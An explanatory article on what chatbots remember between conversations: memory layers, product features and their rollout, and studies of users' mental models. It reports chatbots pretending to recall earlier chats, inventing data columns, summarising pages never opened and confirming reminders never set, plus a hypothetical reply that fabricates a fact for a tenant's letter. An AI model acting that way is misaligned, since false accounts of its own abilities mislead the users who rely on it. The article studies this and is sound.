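# What users believe chatbots remember between conversations

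## What can carry over from one conversation to the next

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and similar chatbots divide their use into separate conversations, also called sessions or chats. When a user starts a new one, some things carry over and others don't. Users form beliefs about which, such as whether the chatbot will remember their name, pick up last month's draft, or send the reminder it offered to send. They may leave out a fact the chatbot needs because they expect it to remember, or type in things they would otherwise have kept to themselves because they expect it to forget.

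Until February 2024, ChatGPT carried nothing about a user from one conversation to the next except standing instructions the user had written. The obvious mistake was to expect it to remember more than it did. Developers have since added memory features, which are on by default in several products, so it is now just as easy to expect too little. What a chatbot remembers depends on the product, date, subscription, country and settings. The answer also depends on what a person means by "remember", since the word covers several processes that run separately.

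### What happens when a user sends a message

A chatbot product has two main parts. One is a large language model, a very large set of numbers called weights that the developer fixes by training the model on text. The other is ordinary software that handles accounts, stores chats and selects the text the model receives.

When the user presses enter, the software assembles one long text. It includes the developer's instructions to the model, the conversation so far, any documents or search results the product has fetched, and the new message. The text a model can take into account when it writes a reply is its context window, and the window has a maximum length. From this text the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If C is the context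 and W the weights, all the model ever supplies is

P(next token | C, W).

Sometimes the output is a request to use a tool, such as a web search. The software then runs the tool, adds the result to C and calls the model again.

Replying to a user does not change a language model's weights. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) makes this central to his account of how such systems work. He explains that training happens offline and that the model does not go on learning from the people who use it. A conversation has continuity because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

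Suppose a user asks for a curry recipe on Monday and mentions a peanut allergy. Ten minutes later they ask for a dessert, and the reply can avoid peanuts because the mention of the allergy is still in the model's context, the text it processes to produce a reply. The following Monday they open a new chat and ask for a satay sauce. The model's weights contain nothing about the earlier conversation, so the allergy can affect the answer only if the software adds it to the new chat's context. Every chatbot memory feature is some rule for adding such information.

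The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* how the first version of ChatGPT's memory worked. OpenAI gave the model a tool named "bio" at the start of every conversation. When the model sent a note to that tool, ChatGPT saved the note and added it to the context of later conversations. A note such as "The user is allergic to peanuts" would therefore already be in the context when the user asked the satay question. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, stores equivalent notes in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which is separate from the language model's weights.

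### Three layers, and two opposite errors

Lin sorts these systems' memory into three layers. Parametric memory is what the weights encode, a lossy compression of the training text. Contextual memory is the material in the context window. External memory is everything the product keeps outside the model, including logs, user profiles and document collections. The product's software can select pieces of it to put into the context. In the example, parametric memory supplies the knowledge that satay contains peanuts, contextual memory holds the user's remark from ten minutes ago, and only external memory can bring the remark back a week later.

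People who merge the layers can make opposite mistakes. Some treat the chatbot as an ever-growing diary that learns from each conversation and keeps their secrets. Others suppose that it generates every reply in isolation and that any continuity is a trick of the interface. The first belief has some basis, because a chatbot adapts to what a user tells it within a session and some products store facts about the user. The second also has some basis, because engineers call the models "stateless", but the term means only that the weights stay fixed during use. It describes the model, not the product the user is dealing with. Lin would replace the question "does the model remember me?" with questions about where the product stores information, how long it keeps it, and how it reuses it.

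Lin's argument is conceptual, and he does not count how many people make the errors he classifies. His external layer is also too coarse for users, because it puts a server log that the chatbot never consults in the same class as a profile that shapes its answers. The problem shows in his criticism of the American Psychological Association, which advises authors that whoever runs a generative AI system will likely have access to what they enter. Lin objects that this advice treats logging, retention and reuse as a single risk, but it holds up rather well for ordinary consumer accounts. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google tells users that human reviewers look at some of the data it collects and asks them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Lin is right that deployments differ, and a business account may have quite different terms. But a person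 deciding what to type needs to know about the log and the profile separately.

### Five things that users run together

A person who asks whether a chatbot "remembers" may be asking about the current session, product memory, retention, training, or the chatbot's ability to act after its reply ends. A product can have any of these without the others.

Within a single session, the model can use the whole conversation as long as it fits in the context window. In a very long chat, the early messages may drop out, so the chatbot can lose track of something the user said earlier in the same session.

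Product memory is information about a user that the product stores outside the model and adds to later sessions. One form is saved memories, which are separate items that the user can list and delete. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an instruction that a user can type into the settings or tell Gemini to remember. The other form is chat-history memory, which the product draws from past sessions in general, without a fixed list of items. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT may also use files the user has stored with it and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. A chatbot can therefore use information that the user never gave it in a conversation. It can also miss things the user has told it. OpenAI states that memory does not keep every detail and that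 ChatGPT looks for past context only when the context seems likely to improve a reply.

Retention means that the provider keeps chats or logs on its servers, whether or not the chatbot uses them in replies. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can change this to three or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion. If human reviewers have examined a chat, Google detaches it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Microsoft also stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default.

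The developer may also use stored chats to train a later model, which changes that model's weights for everybody. This is the only one of the five that affects parametric memory, and it is a poor way to remember a particular person. Microsoft says that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details from conversations before training on them. Training still raises a privacy question because models can reproduce fragments of their training text, though Lin notes that this happens especially with boilerplate and famous passages. The setting for training is usually separate from the setting for memory. Copilot users can refuse training and keep personalisation. In ChatGPT, the training switch on personal accounts is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and turning it off leaves memory on. Someone who turns it off to make the chatbot forget them has changed whether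 their chats are used for training, but the chatbot will still greet them by name.

A chatbot's ability to act after a reply ends does not depend on any of Lin's three layers. A model runs only when software calls it, so a reminder on Thursday needs either a scheduler that starts a new run that day or an agent, which is a program that keeps calling the model and carrying out its tool requests until a task is done. Some products include such software. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can run tasks in the cloud, and Google's experimental Gemini Agent works through websites in a remote browser. Storing the sentence "the user wants a reminder on Thursday" does not start anything on Thursday, and the model may not process that sentence again until the user returns on Friday. Conversely, Cowork sessions that run locally on the user's computer carry out tasks but do not use memory, according to Anthropic's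 *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Users understandably confuse memory, storage and training, because the settings do not always separate them. Microsoft has separate controls for personalisation, model training, personalised advertising and the storage of chat history. Google combines more of these functions in one setting, Keep Activity. When it is off, future Gemini chats are not saved to the user's activity record, Google does not train on them unless the user sends feedback, and Gemini Agent is unavailable. Google still keeps the chats for 72 hours. Gemini's memory also draws on the chats in the activity record, so a user who thinks of memory, storage and training as one thing is wrong about how they work but roughly right about what the setting affects.

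Chat-history memory has also made retained conversations part of product memory. The provider used to keep old ChatGPT conversations, which users could reread in the sidebar, but they had no effect on new chats. Then ChatGPT began to draw on them in its replies.

### How memory arrived

OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small share of ChatGPT's users on 13 February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. The feature launched for paying subscribers that spring, though VentureBeat reported that the launch excluded Europe and South Korea. Free accounts had it by 5 September 2024. In practice, it depended on strong cues, such as an explicit "remember this". *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of a later system, compares the feature to a conversation partner who writes down a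 few points and forgets everything else.

Chat-history memory followed on 10 April 2025. It let ChatGPT refer to all of a user's past conversations, including those the user hadn't asked it to remember. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported at the time that Plus and Pro subscribers got it first, except in the European Economic Area and the UK. Free users received a lighter version from 3 June 2025, with what OpenAI called short-term continuity. OpenAI said it would not use past chats by default for people who had already opted out of memory, which implies that everyone else was included unless they opted out.

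OpenAI announced ChatGPT's current memory system on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, goes through many conversations and updates a summary of the user. In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a memory that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. This work between sessions revises the memory and does not carry out tasks for the user. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a change from a list that the user managed to a profile that the product writes, partly from inference. The system came first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and free accounts to follow over the next weeks. Users can go back to the list where that option is available.

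The other large products have converged on similar defaults:

- **Gemini** began learning from past chats in 2025, with the setting on by default, as Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced. In February 2026 the feature reached free users everywhere except Europe, 9to5Google (2026) reported. It has since come to the UK, again on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.
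- **Claude** started in August 2025 with something much narrower. It searched old chats when the user asked and kept no profile, a contrast with ChatGPT that Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* drew at the time. When memory proper reached Pro and Max subscribers, they had to turn it on themselves, according to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*. Free users got it in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported. Anthropic now has it on by default for all individual plans.
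- **Copilot** has personalisation on by default wherever Microsoft offers it. Microsoft's list of exceptions covers users who are not signed in and users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam.

Someone who read in 2025 that Claude looks at old chats only when asked learned something true, and had no obligation to check it again.

### One belief, several answers

The belief "it will know my allergy next week" concerns a user with an ordinary personal account who mentions a food allergy in one chat and opens a new chat seven days later. "Likely" in the table means that the product may use that fact, but the developer does not promise that it will.

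| Product and date | Setting or circumstance | Is the belief true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 2024 | Any | False, unless the user wrote the allergy into the custom instructions | The product had no memory of past chats |
| ChatGPT, late 2024 | Saved memories on | True if the user asked ChatGPT to remember it; otherwise doubtful | OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unprompted |
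| ChatGPT Plus in the UK, 10 April 2025 | Saved memories on | As in late 2024 | Chat-history memory had not reached the UK, as Neowin reported |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Memory on | Likely | OpenAI says that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it |
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | The user mentioned the allergy only in a temporary chat | False | Temporary chats create no memories |
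| Gemini, 2026 | Memory on | Likely | Google says that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats |
| Claude, 2026 | Default settings | False | Memory leaves out health topics |
| Claude, 2026 | "Include sensitive topics in memory" on before the chat | True, by design | A gluten allergy is Anthropic's own example |
| Copilot, mid-2026 | Personalisation on, outside the separate Copilot Health feature | False, by design | Microsoft filters out health-related information |

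The two entries for Claude are based on Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, which also explains that the setting does not cover conversations from before it was turned on. A user who mentioned the allergy before then has to mention it again.

The privacy filters in Claude and Copilot also remove facts that the user might badly want the chatbot to keep, such as an allergy. Someone who has seen either product recall their job and writing style has good reason to assume that it will recall the allergy too. Claude reduces this problem by showing a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive. On paid plans, it can also search for the old conversation if the user thinks to ask.

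## How users picture chatbot memory

Few people read the help page on what a chatbot stores before telling it about an allergy. They rely on a mental model, their idea of how the system works, which may be wrong. This model affects whether they mention the allergy at all and whether they repeat it in a later conversation.

The most detailed account of these pictures comes from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*. They interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mostly students, and asked mainly about ChatGPT. Participants explained how they thought its memory worked, how they used it and what worried them about it. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes and identified four mental models: memory that ends with the chat, memory as further training, memory that selects and summarises, and no picture at all, as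 some participants admitted.

### Four mental models

One participant said that memory "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". People with this view think of a chat as a buffer that empties when they leave it, so when the chatbot got stuck on a flawed instruction, they opened a new chat to reset it. This works, except that anything the product has saved to memory carries over to the new chat.

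Zhang, Ma and colleagues also expect these users to reveal more, because the users believe that what they type will vanish. The interviews do not support this reasonable guess. The participant quoted above filters out important personal data before typing, and the other person the researchers quote for this picture worried about leaks of unpublished work. A person can consistently believe that the chatbot forgets and that the company keeps a copy, and both were true of ChatGPT in January 2024.

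Other participants imagined that their chats are used to train the model itself. One pictured the developer collecting new information and "then conducting further training". Another asked whether the developer relabels old chats and feeds them back in. If memory worked this way, a secret typed today could appear in a stranger's answer next year, and deleting the chat would not remove it from the model. One of these participants worried about proprietary source code, and the other about the developer training on their data from the start.

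This is wrong as a description of product memory, but it is closer to the truth about what developers may do with stored chats, so the caution it produces is still useful. It misleads people mainly in the settings, where they may mistake the training switch for a memory switch. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study from before ChatGPT had memory, reports a more comforting variant, in which several people who knew that their input became training data thought they had their own personalised model.

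Participants with some technical background more often described software that picks out and condenses what a user tells it. A software engineering student thought it would "extract what points it needs to remember" and put them in a separate store, which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. The student looked forward to not always having to spell out what information they needed. That is reasonable if the product has saved the right fact, but otherwise the request may be too vague. Another participant had a similar picture, describing memory as the model's own summary of the input, but wanted to avoid it. This person erased identifying details before typing and hoped that each run of the model would be independent of the others.

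Zhang, Ma and colleagues also place under this heading a participant who thought the chatbot adds the text of the dialogue to each question. This accurately describes the context window but doesn't address what carries over to the next session.

Another participant said, "I don't know how it works", and several others didn't know either. One was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function at all. One thought memory meant uploading a document and getting answers that fitted the user's preferences. An AI researcher in the sample had never used the feature. Not knowing also led to different habits. The participant quoted above kept political views out of the chat, while another had turned the feature on, never opened the page for managing it, and guessed ChatGPT might use every stored memory by default.

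The four models classify remarks better than people. One participant made remarks that fit two of the models, first explaining that memory relies on neural networks and then adding that the specifics were unclear. The training picture, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues call prevalent, rests on quotations from two participants, both of whom were guessing. Most people will answer an interviewer who asks how memory works, even if they had never thought about it before.

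### What ChatGPT could do at the time

Shuning Zhang, who led this study, had already led a larger round of interviews for *Ghost of the past* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited 40 Chinese participants, with a mean age of 22.6, on a campus through snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The interviews were groundwork for MemoAnalyzer, a browser plug-in that shows users what private information their chats reveal.

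Only five of the 40 participants understood long-term memory, which lasts from one session to another. Even some frequent users believed, for instance, that memory stayed within a single chat or that other users could share it. Thirty had not noticed any notification when the product added something to memory, and 35 had never opened the page that lists saved memories. Of the five who had opened it, three deleted everything and two kept everything. One typical comment was "I never considered GPT has this function before this day."

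Zhang, Ye and colleagues treat this as a failure of awareness, and much of it probably was. But some of these people may have been describing their own accounts correctly. The interviewers drew on OpenAI's announcement of saved memories, so the interviews took place after 13 February 2024. Before the paper came out in October, the team also built the plug-in and ran a five-day trial of it, so most of the interviews probably happened before free accounts got memory, which they had by 5 September. A student with a free account who said in June that ChatGPT forgot everything at the end of a chat would very likely have been right. The paper does not report how many of the 40 paid for ChatGPT.

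The 18 later interviews are harder to date. Participants listed GPT-4o among the models they used, so the interviews took place between its release in May 2024 and the paper's publication in August 2025. One participant complained that ChatGPT says which memory it has updated but never which one it has used. That sounds like the saved memories feature, and several people still listed GPT-3.5, so most of the interviews probably took place before chat-history memory was introduced in April 2025. Ten of the 18 participants also used Kimi, a Chinese chatbot. Zhang, Ma and colleagues do not report whose accounts had memory switched on.

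The table compares the three substantive pictures with what ChatGPT did in each period, for an account with the current memory feature switched on.

| Picture | Before 13 February 2024 | Saved memories, 2024 | Chat-history memory, from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory ends with the chat | Right, apart from custom instructions | Wrong once ChatGPT had saved something | Wrong |
| Memory is further training of the model | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
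| Memory selects and summarises | Wrong, since there was nothing to select for | Right | Right in outline |

The picture of a buffer has become the least accurate of the three, and it is now wrong for most people who keep the default settings. Both sets of interviews also predate ChatGPT's June 2026 memory system, which gives users an editable summary of themselves (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT memory with a new personalization system*). Reading that summary might teach people the third picture faster than any help page, but the interviews are too early to show whether it has.

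### Where the pictures come from

Neither team traced a participant's belief to its origin, so the likely sources have to be inferred from what people said and what they could see.

The word "memory" encourages users to compare chatbots with people. One of the 18 participants said that a chatbot with memory would be "like someone who knows you", and liked that closeness. Tulane University asked students about a free tool with the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT, and found that many kept paying for ChatGPT Plus because "It just knows me." Experts talk this way too. When ChatGPT began to draw on all past chats, the OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy worried that it would "think worse of me" for a beginner's question he had asked seven months earlier, VentureBeat reported. He may have been joking, but a trace of the old question in the context could make later answers more elementary, even if ChatGPT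 had no opinion of him.

It is less clear how far people take the comparison. Zhang, Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that people who see a conversational agent as human-like disclose more to it and overrate its competence. However, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that only a minority of 4,076 ChatGPT users surveyed in November 2024 considered ChatGPT a friend, with a slightly higher share among the heaviest users. Participation was voluntary, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong feelings about ChatGPT, and the survey was about attachment, not memory. Users may also contrast chatbot memory with human memory. The 20 ChatGPT users interviewed by Chen, Molina and colleagues for *AI Never Forgets* (2026) saw its memory as unforgetting, detailed, accurate and free of emotion. This view overestimates ChatGPT's memory,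 which OpenAI states does not keep every detail.

Experience with older products is the simplest explanation for the buffer. ChatGPT spent more than a year without memory, and people who used it then learned to paste the background in again each time, a habit nothing forces them to unlearn. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 1,200 donated ChatGPT histories and found at least one saved memory in 766 of them. The other 434 users, more than a third, had no saved memory that could have shown them they were wrong.

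The interface should correct this picture but does so only weakly. The sidebar lists each chat under its own title, which fits the idea that chats are sealed off from each other. TweakTown's *ChatGPT AI now has a memory* reported that OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice after its first test of saved memories. Users could hover over the notice to open the full list of memories. But a small notice is easy to overlook beside the answer the user came for. It also appears when something is saved, which may be weeks before that memory changes a reply. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's settings have separate switches named "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history", but these labels mostly help users who already know that there are two kinds of memory.

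Companies and journalists also offer users pictures of chatbot memory. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI's slogan "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes" and Google's claim that Gemini "understands you". OpenAI's slogan could equally describe a model that trains on its user or one that keeps a file of notes. Popular Science's *ChatGPT remembers things about you now* described memories as "exactly what they sound like", and DailyAI ran the headline *ChatGPT now remembers everything you’ve ever told it* (2025). A reader who saw only the headlines would picture something like the ever-growing diary that Lin warns about.

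Around February 2026, OpenAI's memory FAQ told users that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers" and that they could teach it something new by saying so, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026). *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's documentation also says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. A user who remembers only the first statement will think ChatGPT saves nothing unless they tell it to.

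ChatGPT's records show that users rarely tell it what to remember. Dash and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries. The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. Only 25 of the 80 users had ever made one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* puts the share at 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. A search for fixed phrases will miss some requests, such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the 4% is probably a little low, but the search would have to have missed a great many for the notebook picture to be accurate. The records fit the picture of active selection much better, since Dash and colleagues judged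 that 84% of the entries were grounded directly in what the user had written.

Users can also ask the chatbot how its memory works, but this is a poor way to find out. The model's only information about the software around it comes from its training text and the current context. The training text may describe an older version of the product, and the developer's instructions may leave out the detail the user wants, but the answer will still be fluent. It is understandable if users believe it. Even Garimella, a researcher who had the logs of 1,200 users, introduced his explanation of when memories get saved with the words "According to ChatGPT".

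### Leading questions and young samples

Both of Zhang's studies gave participants information before or while asking what they believed. The consent form for the 2025 interviews defined memory as a feature that stores users' past preferences and personal information for future use, and named ChatGPT as a product that has it. The interviewers then explained retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of text and adds the relevant pieces to the model's context. They asked how memory works only after this explanation.

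This affects some of the four models more than others. Someone who has just heard about a store and a search may repeat that description, so the briefing could partly explain why people described memory as selection and summary. Two people held the buffer model, saying that memory ends with the chat, even after reading a form that implied otherwise, which makes it more credible that they really believed it.

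In the 2024 interviews, the interviewers first asked an open question about how memory works, then asked, "Are you aware that LLMs sometimes remember things you've said before?" The second question is hard to answer by saying that they don't. Later the interviewers explained the mechanism and asked about its privacy threats, so the 35 of 40 participants who wanted to manage their memories for privacy reasons had just been thinking about threats. One count is unusable because the paper describes the same 28 participants as unaware of how ChatGPT uses memory and, in the next sentence, as aware of it. The paper also doesn't explain what someone had to say to be counted among the five who understood.

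Even with perfect questions, the numbers would be small. If the 40 had been a random sample, five out of 40 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 4% and 27%. They were not random, and people who recruit their friends tend to recruit people who have heard the same things. Interviews with 18 people are good for discovering that a belief exists, and even there they have gaps. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people holds a belief is

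1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the share of all users who hold it. With n = 18, a belief held by one user in ten has an 85% chance of turning up, and one held by one user in twenty has a 60% chance. There may well be a fifth picture.

Age also matters. Zhang, Ye and colleagues argue that the general public would find the mechanism harder to understand than university students do. A YouGov (2026) poll gives this some support, with 60% of Gen Z but only 18% of Baby Boomers correctly identifying the term "LLM". Among daily AI users, 41% did. However, knowing the term is only weak evidence that someone knows what a product stores, and an older person who assumes that every website keeps everything may be making a safer assumption than an engineering student.

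### Surveys of awareness

No representative survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reported how many chatbot users know that product memory exists, or how many hold each of the four pictures. Such a survey would be possible, since population surveys already ask about chatbot use. In February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots daily and 51% did not use them at all, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026).

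The survey closest to this subject appears in *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, by Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues. They questioned 150 people, and 55 of them, primarily college students, supplied the contents of their ChatGPT memory. They report that "a significant number" did not know about the feature and that most lacked detailed knowledge of how to manage it. These findings agree with the interviews, but both samples skew towards young, educated people.

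Larger surveys have covered privacy in general. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 US chatbot users about their privacy perceptions and practices. *Hoovered Up as a Data Point* (2025) reports another online survey of regular users, conducted because earlier work consisted of small interview studies. *What should AI forget?* (2026) is more closely related to memory, but its survey excluded anyone who had never wanted an AI to forget something. It therefore left out people who had never thought about the matter, whom a survey of awareness would need to count.

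In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), which has the best figure on a related belief, 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that their conversations with chatbots are used for training. DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy and so has a commercial interest in the topic, ran the study itself with 1,944 US adults and set quotas for age, gender and region (PPC Land, 2026). The two interviewees who thought that memory was a form of training were wrong about memory, but they understood that conversations are used for training, which about half of the US sample did not know or were not sure about.

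In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) studied how personalisation changes a chatbot's replies by having 400 US users of ChatGPT and 400 of Gemini enter the same prompts into their own accounts. They also had the ChatGPT users open the memory settings and count their saved memories, then asked them, "Did you know that ChatGPT had this memory feature?" The paper does not report how many said yes, but the researchers have released their anonymised data, so if it includes that question, someone could easily count the answers. The figure would need careful interpretation, because the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white men and women from an online panel, and half of those who started the survey dropped out, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot account.

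## Expecting the chatbot to recall an earlier conversation

In some chat logs, users refer to an earlier conversation that the chatbot cannot access. These logs add to the evidence from interviews and surveys because they record what people type when they want something done, rather than what they tell a researcher about memory. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for this and similar mistakes in 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python. They first posted the study in October 2025 and have since revised and enlarged it.

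The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to share their transcripts in return for access. It had no user accounts, and the software sent the model only the current conversation and gave it no tools, so anyone who expected the chatbot to recall an earlier session, open a web page or run a program was wrong, whatever their settings.

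### Eight conversations out of 11,429

O'Brien and colleagues defined eight capabilities that users might wrongly assume chatbots have, then used language models to reduce the number of conversations they had to read. The first model checked every conversation against all eight definitions and was told to flag even doubtful matches. A second model re-examined the 2,080 flags and dropped about half. A third applied the final definitions to what was left, and at least one researcher then read each remaining conversation and accepted or rejected the labels. After the team removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 hand-read conversations remained, and 450 of them contained at least one of the eight mistakes.

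| What the user took for granted | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can read web pages | "look at this website" | 221 |
| It works like a calculator | A request for the value of an integral | 85 |
| It can run code | "can you compile and run the code?" | 84 |
| It can produce pictures or sound | "make an image of a horse with 3 heads" | 62 |
| It can recall an earlier session | A request to repeat an instruction given "earlier" | 8 |
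| It can act on the user's computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
| It knows the latest software versions | A request to update code to "the latest openai api" | 6 |
| It obeys a command to reset the chat | "clear" | 5 |

Some conversations contain more than one mistake, so the counts add up to more than 450.

Eight conversations in 11,429 is fewer than one in a thousand, but this is a lower bound. The first model's flags varied from run to run, and the team ran it over the collection only once. No person checked the flags that the second model dropped. In an earlier round, two of the researchers read 500 random conversations and found signs of a mistake in 50 (10%), compared with 4% in the full study. The earlier round used eleven categories, some of them looser, which probably explains part of the gap.

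For memory, the labelling rule matters more than the screening. A conversation counted only if the user explicitly mentioned an earlier session, with words such as "last time" or "yesterday", and did not paste in the material the request needed. But a user who fully relies on recall has no reason to mention the earlier session. They type a short request that omits what they think the chatbot knows, and it looks like any other vague request in the log. The eight conversations therefore include only users who happened to make their belief explicit.

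The count may also include people who didn't expect the chatbot to remember earlier conversations. One user asked "do you remember our last convo?", learned that the chatbot couldn't, and went on to a new task. That user may have asked only to find out, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that some users may have been testing the chatbot. WildChat's users also probably came disproportionately from the IT community, so the figures can't establish how common the expectation is among chatbot users in general.

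The five people who typed "clear", or something close to it, seem to have expected it to reset the chat, since the word empties the screen in many command-line programs. In one conversation the model replied "Understood!" and offered further help. Another user, who typed "clear this page" while working on a web scraper, received a Python function for clearing output. The model never explained that the command did not exist. All five carried on, usually with a new task, but the old messages stayed in the conversation and could still affect the replies. They could have avoided this by opening a new chat.

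### Replies that leave the belief in place

O'Brien and colleagues describe five of the eight memory cases, and the chatbot's replies vary considerably. One user had forgotten a system message, an instruction about how the model should behave, and asked the chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot replied that it retained nothing between interactions and that the user would have to provide the message again. Another user wanted "the previous programming problem" redone with the answers in dollars and cents. The chatbot asked for more detail without mentioning that it had no record of the problem, and the user supplied the detail. This made the task possible, but the user could easily have concluded that the chatbot had only needed a reminder.

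A third user began, "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", and pasted in a script. When the model described the script in general terms, the user objected that the two of them had been improving somebody else's code in Google Colab, an online programming environment. Later the user insisted, "i gave you the script already". The script was in the chat by then, but the model lacked the background, such as which corrections it had suggested and what remained to be done.

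The most misleading reply was "Would you like to continue our conversation?", sent to a user whose laptop had died during a conversation about physics. The reply implied that the model could resume that conversation, but the model had no access to it.

Across all eight kinds of mistake, 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%) contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot". The researchers searched for set phrases, so they missed milder admissions that the chatbot couldn't do something. Refusals appeared in 62.9% of the conversations in which users wanted pictures or sound, but in only 25.3% of those in which users expected the chatbot to read the web. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on how easily a model can fake the result. A model that produces only text can't fake a picture, but it can write a convincing summary of a page it has never opened. The logs also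 include fabricated output from programs that never ran and confirmation of a reminder that was never set.

This may also explain why some mistakes persist. The researchers counted each internet address as one user and found that 26 of the 144 people who expected web access did so in more than one conversation. The 62 requests for pictures or sound came from 62 different addresses. People may stop making a request after they see it fail, but a plausible summary gives them no reason to stop. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the disappointed users may have left the site instead. Their labelling rules also excluded people who accepted code in place of a picture, which raises the refusal rate for the picture and sound group.

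Eight cases are too few to test whether the explanation holds for memory, but they are consistent with it. A model can offer to resume a physics conversation without knowing what was in it. The pretence is likely to fail only when the user needs a particular detail, and the model can invent that too. Current models may do this more or less often, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that other models respond as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

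### How the belief spoils an instruction

Users treat a chatbot much as they would a person they have already talked to, and don't repeat everything they discussed before. *Leto* (2026), a paper on memory software, notes that requests in a long task rarely restate what earlier sessions established. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that the reply will be of little use if the earlier messages are missing from the context.

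The model can still reply, and it tends to fill in the missing information with whatever usually accompanies such a request. In WildChat, some users linked to datasets that the model couldn't open. For the well-known Titanic passenger dataset, the model guessed the column names correctly, presumably because they appeared many times in its training text. For a more obscure weather dataset, it invented columns for the month, day and hour. When the program failed, the model told the user to check that those columns existed and didn't mention that it had made them up. What a person said in an earlier chat is usually more like the weather data, because it is particular to them and the model has no good basis for guessing it.

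Suppose a tenant named Maya tells a chatbot on Monday that her landlord has kept £400 of her deposit because of a carpet stain, which was already listed in the inventory from the day she moved in. She adds that any letter to him must stay friendly because she needs a reference from him. On Friday she opens a new chat and types, "Write the letter to my landlord about the deposit. One page." The product has no memory of earlier chats, so the model has only this message to work from.

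The chatbot may ask Maya for the missing details. In a good reply, it says that it can't see Monday's conversation and asks for the amount, the landlord's reason, her evidence and the tone she wants. She only has to send one more message, and she now knows to include the facts next time. If the chatbot asks only what she would like to cover, she may answer "what we discussed", and it still won't have the details it needs.

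The chatbot may guess what Maya wants. Many letters about deposits demand the full sum within 14 days and threaten legal action, so it writes one of those, with a blank for the amount. Maya notices the blank and fills it in. But nothing in the draft shows that it is missing the inventory, which is her best argument, or the friendly tone she had requested. If she is in a hurry, she may send the threat to a landlord she will later ask for a reference.

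The chatbot may instead respond as if it remembered. The reply begins, "Of course, here is the letter we planned," and states that Maya had the carpet professionally cleaned, a common argument in such disputes. Since the letter supposedly comes from Monday's conversation, she may think she mentioned a cleaner and sign a false statement. The reply also seems to prove that the chatbot remembers, so next week she'll leave out even more.

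### When the product remembers some of it

Now suppose the chatbot has a memory feature, which has stored that Maya is disputing a £400 deduction from her deposit. Friday's letter gives the right amount but still leaves out the inventory and the reference. Without a blank where the amount should be, Maya has less reason to suspect that anything is missing. One correct detail is good evidence that the chatbot has memory, but it doesn't tell her much about whether the chatbot has kept the rest.

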